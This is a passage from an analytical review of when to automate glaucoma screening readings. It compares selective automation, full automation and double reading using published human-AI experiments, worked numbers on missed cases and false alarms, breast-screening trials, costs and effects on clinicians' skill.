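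Only some of this variation helps decide which readings to automate. The stage of the disease is unknown when the photograph arrives, and an early case that the software confidently misses gets the same result as a healthy eye. Picture quality and the make of camera are easier to use because a screening programme can check both before it accepts a result. For everything else, the programme has to rely on the software's estimate of its own reliability. In tests on stored glaucoma photographs, some of these estimates picked out likely errors, but often only with familiar cameras or when few readings were deferred.

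Results from chest X-rays are also mixed. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used radiologists' actual readings of 324 X-rays, whereas most research on passing cases to people simulates the human readers. Across 14 possible findings, such as an enlarged heart, the software's overall accuracy was 92.0% and the radiologists' was 91.9%. A system that chose between the two also reached 92.0%, so passing cases to radiologists did not improve overall accuracy.

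Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the system had a third option, a radiologist who could see the software's output. It then passed 38% of cases to a radiologist. However, it did equally well when given only the name of the finding, without the X-ray or the software's output. It had probably learned which findings each reader judged most accurately, rather than which X-rays were hard. In glaucoma screening, the question is the same for every eye, so the name of the finding would not help the system choose a reader. Sun and colleagues also pooled the radiologists into one composite reader, which hides differences between individuals.

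### Whether clinicians do better on those eyes

Comparisons between clinicians and software do not consistently favour either. In Bangalore, software found far more glaucoma than specialists who read the same patients' photographs. *Performance of a Deep Learning System and Performance of Optometrists* reports the reverse for UK photographs. The software had a sensitivity of 33.3% and a specificity of 97.4%, while 11 Australian optometrists had a sensitivity of 65.1% and a specificity of 85.5%.

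Much of that difference comes from the referral threshold. The study reports AUCs of 0.654 for the software and 0.753 for the optometrists, but each is the average of sensitivity and specificity at a single threshold. On the signal detection measure of skill, the software scores about 1.5 and the optometrists about 1.4. The software's threshold was far too strict for screening, but it may have ranked the eyes about as well as the optometrists.

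These figures are also averages over all eyes, whereas the third premise concerns the hard ones. Clinicians may be much less accurate on those, and a programme would have to measure their accuracy.

A theoretical result also casts doubt on second opinions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat an AI's advice as independent evidence even though it draws on information they already have. In this model, if the overlap is large enough, a person with AI advice never does better than both the AI alone and the person alone, however capable the AI is. The overlap is large when a clinician and an algorithm examine the same photograph, and smaller if the clinician also knows the patient's eye pressure, history or OCT results.

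### When software advises on every case

The main experimental evidence against combining clinicians and software comes from Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short*. They recruited 87 optometrists with a median of nine years' experience. Each optometrist assessed 20 patients online, using visual field tests, OCT results and clinical data but no fundus photographs. The options were referral to a glaucoma specialist within three months, referral in three to 12 months, and no referral for now. The correct answer depended on whether and when the patient later had glaucoma surgery.

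The optometrists judged five patients without help, then five with each of three kinds of AI advice, in random order. One kind gave only a recommendation. Another added the three factors that had most influenced the recommendation, and a third added a scorecard with points for each factor. The researchers selected the cases so that the advice was right for four of the five patients in each set.

| Advice | Correct decisions | Followed the advice when it was wrong |
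|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | – |
| Recommendation only | 58% | 77% |
| With the three main factors | 60% | 92% |
| With a scorecard | 62% | 85% |

AI advice raised the optometrists' average accuracy from 50.8% to 59.9%, but the AI alone scored 80%. The differences between the three kinds of advice were not statistically significant. The published agreement rates imply that the optometrists rejected about 26% of correct advice and only about 15% of wrong advice. The figure for wrong advice is uncertain because each set contained only one wrong recommendation.

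The AI's lead of 20 percentage points is probably too large, because its 80% accuracy resulted from how the cases were chosen. On a separate test set, the deep learning model recognised only 35% of patients who needed surgery within three months and 23% of those who needed it later in the year. With those rates and the experiment's mix of patients, it would have been right about 64% of the time, as would the scorecard model. The optometrists would presumably also have done worse with poorer advice. Practice may explain some of their improvement, since they always did the unaided cases first.

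Gomez and colleagues had the AI advise on every case but gave the optometrists the final say on all 20 patients, so they could overrule the AI when it was right. Selective automation would instead divide the cases between the software and the optometrists. On the cases the software keeps, nobody overrules its correct readings or catches its errors. The experiment did not test such a system, but it bears on the third premise. The unaided optometrists were right about half the time, so passing them a case would help only if the AI had less than an even chance of being right about it.

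A Japanese experiment with fundus photographs had a similar result. Kashiwagi, Toyoura and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists’ judgments in glaucoma*, asked 45 ophthalmologists to classify 120 photographs as healthy or as mild, moderate or severe glaucoma. At least a week later, they repeated the task with simulated AI advice that was deliberately wrong for 30% of the photographs. Their accuracy rose from 48.4% to 59.6%, still below the 70% they would have scored by always following the advice.

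Wrong advice affected trainees more than experts. Trainees correctly classified 85% of healthy eyes when the advice was right, but only 52% when it wrongly indicated mild glaucoma. For experts, the figures were 90% and 81%. The researchers had told both groups that the system was highly accurate, which may have made the trainees and experts more willing to follow it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found the same pattern across 106 experiments in many fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. But combinations beat both when people alone were more accurate than the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. They averaged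 a gain of 0.22 standard deviations over the better of the two alone, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) more directly compares giving people AI advice with dividing cases between people and AI, using fact-checking as the task. The researchers asked people online to judge whether statements were true, and tested several ways of using an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true.

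| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | about 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

Letting the AI decide the statements it was confident about and leaving the rest to the participants worked better than having it advise them on every statement. Adding advice on the rest made almost no difference. This supports selective automation, but the participants could search the web and the AI could not, an advantage that a second reader of a fundus photograph lacks. The AI's probabilities were also well calibrated for these statements, but a glaucoma network's scores may not be well calibrated in a new clinic.

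The benefit may also be temporary. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if they replaced GPT-4o, the model in their experiment, with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best division would still leave some statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. If glaucoma software improves in the same way, clinicians who see only the photograph will have less to add.

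### Rival workflows

A programme could also let the software decide every gradable photograph and automatically refer anyone whose photograph is ungradable. Alternatively, clinicians could read only the photographs that the software flags. The software could also read alongside a clinician, with a second clinician settling disagreements. The table applies these designs to the same 10,000 eyes, assuming that readers' errors are independent and that, in the automatic-referral design, 500 of the hard eyes, 30 of them with glaucoma, have ungradable photographs.

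| Workflow | Clinicians' readings | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective automation | 2,000 | 54 | 498 |
| Full automation, ungradable photographs referred | 0 | 60 | 1,062 |
| Clinicians read only what the software flags | 974 | 120 | 56 |
| Software as one of two readers | 11,332 | 36 | 149 |

Full automation with automatic referral needs no readers, but it sends more than twice as many healthy people to hospital as the split does, which can be expensive. Udenia and colleagues describe a Dutch economic model of AI glaucoma screening in which specificity affected cost-effectiveness more than sensitivity did, because each false alarm leads to further appointments and tests.

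Having clinicians read only the photographs flagged by the software nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more glaucoma than the other designs. It would miss 82 cases, more than the software alone, even if the clinicians' and the software's errors overlapped as much as their accuracy allows. Developers usually try to limit missed cases by setting a low threshold for flagging. Park and colleagues' Seoul simulations used thresholds chosen on other data to target 99% sensitivity. But on the hospital's own photographs, Baek and colleagues found that the software detected 93% of diabetic retinopathy cases and 93% of macular degeneration cases.

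The number of photographs specialists must read also depends on how many diseases the software checks for. In Park and colleagues' simulation, specialists had to read 7% to 17% of photographs when the software checked for any one disease, but 28% to 30% when it checked for all three. A diabetic screening programme that added glaucoma would therefore need specialists to read more photographs than its software already flags.

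Using the software as one of two readers gives the best accuracy in the table, but it needs more than five times as many readings as the split. That accuracy figure also depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. If the two clinicians always made the same mistakes, their shared answer would win every vote, and there would be 64 missed cases and 654 false alarms, the same as with clinicians reading alone.

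Researchers have tested selective automation prospectively in breast screening. In a trial described on cancer.fr, the website of France's National Cancer Institute, mammograms from 31,301 women went through two processes in parallel. In one, two radiologists read every mammogram, while in the other, software cleared the low-risk ones and assisted the radiologists with the rest. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the software-assisted process removed about two-thirds of the mammograms from human reading. That process found 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women.

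The trial shows that dividing the cases can work in a real programme, although assistance with the remaining mammograms may explain some of the extra detections. The trial is weaker evidence for glaucoma screening because specialists can disagree about glaucoma even after a full examination, whereas a biopsy can usually settle whether a woman has cancer. A larger Swedish trial used a more cautious design. According to ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, the trial's software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, so a person still read every mammogram.

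Adding people to an automated system can reduce its cost. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* summarises Xie and colleagues' model of diabetic eye screening in Singapore. Screening cost $77 per patient with human graders, $66 with full automation and $62 with partial automation. All three had a sensitivity of 89.9%, but specificity was 81.8% with full automation and 99.6% with partial automation, so avoiding unnecessary referrals probably saved more than the human readings cost. Glaucoma graders are unlikely to achieve such a high specificity.

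### Matching the response to the cause

A case can be hard because the photograph is poor, the camera is unfamiliar or the optic disc is ambiguous. In all three situations, having a clinician read the same photograph is often the wrong response.

If a photograph is poor, the operator should retake it, using drops to widen the pupil if necessary. Udenia and colleagues describe a study of six rural eye centres in India that used drops only when the first photographs were inadequate, and 299 of 303 people got gradable photographs. The review recommends a separate examination for people whose cataracts block the view. It advises against recording them as free of glaucoma, and against treating every ungradable photograph as suspected glaucoma.

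Suppose that poor photographs account for 900 of the 2,000 hard eyes in the worked example, and that retakes turn 600 of these into easy ones. If glaucoma is equally common throughout the hard group, the number of readings falls from 2,000 to 1,400, missed cases from 54 to about 49, and false alarms from 498 to about 465.

With an unfamiliar camera, the software may assign high confidence to photographs that a person should read. A clinic should therefore have people read all the photographs until it has tested the software on its own patients and set a confidence threshold.

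A borderline disc needs new information, such as an OCT scan and a visual field test. If OCT had a sensitivity and specificity of 90% on the remaining 1,400 hard eyes, using it in place of a clinician's reading would reduce missed cases from about 49 to 36 without adding false alarms. This estimate is optimistic, because OCT would probably be less sensitive in early disease. Scans also cost more than readings. A programme with few scanners could use a clinician's reading to decide who needs a scan soonest, but shouldn't treat a reassuring second opinion as proof that a suspicious disc is healthy.

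Tablet-based tests may eventually bring visual field testing closer to patients. But Udenia and colleagues judge the evidence too weak to recommend their routine use, partly because most studies of portable glaucoma devices have only measured agreement with standard equipment.

### Workload, unequal deferral and reading skill

Counting readings exaggerates the time saved. In the worked example, the split removes 80% of readings, but if a hard photograph takes three times as long to read as an easy one, it saves only 57% of reading time. Clinicians might also find it more tiring to read only difficult photographs all day, which these figures don't account for.

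Some groups of patients will have their cases passed to clinicians more often than others. Judging by the German cohort, a system that passed on every photograph rejected for poor quality would send clinicians 10% to 20% of the photographs from people under 40 and 59% of those from the oldest group. This benefits older people if they are examined promptly, but harms them if they have to wait a long time. A programme should report deferral rates and waiting times by age and ethnic group, as well as accuracy.

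Attendance can matter more than how cases are divided. Udenia and colleagues cite a programme in Odisha, India, in which 58% of people referred from community screening attended their examination, compared with 96% of those referred within the hospital. In a randomised trial in New York, helping patients arrange their visits raised attendance from 38.1% to 51.8%. If each eye in the worked example belonged to a different person, the same improvement would get roughly 42 more people with glaucoma examined under the split, more than twice the 18 extra cases that the split finds.

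Clinics with the fewest staff have the most to gain from automation but may struggle to provide people for the readings that aren't automated. In *Using AI to Advance Equity in Eye Care* (Steinzor and Armstrong, 2026), the ophthalmologist Grayson Armstrong says that overwhelmed clinics often lack time even to take the photographs. He expects screening to fail where a primary care office has a camera but no eye specialist to refer patients to.

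Clinicians might also lose reading skill if software takes over most of the work. Kashiwagi and colleagues raise this concern but did not measure it. There is better evidence that AI advice reduces effort. In the fact-checking experiment, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was most uncertain. That is a short-term drop in effort, and only a study that tested clinicians unaided over several years could establish a lasting loss of skill.

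Selective automation would also change the mix of photographs clinicians read. In the worked example, they would no longer read the 8,000 easy photographs, and glaucoma would be present in 6% of the eyes they assessed, up from 3.6%. Trainees would get little practice with ordinary healthy discs, and they need that practice to learn how much healthy discs vary.

A programme can give clinicians some of this practice by having them read a random sample of the photographs the software has cleared, without seeing its answer. Udenia and colleagues recommend such audits to find missed glaucoma. In the worked example, the software clears about 7,470 easy eyes, of which 24 have glaucoma. A sample of 500 would contain only one or two of those 24 on average, too few for a small clinic to estimate the miss rate on its own.
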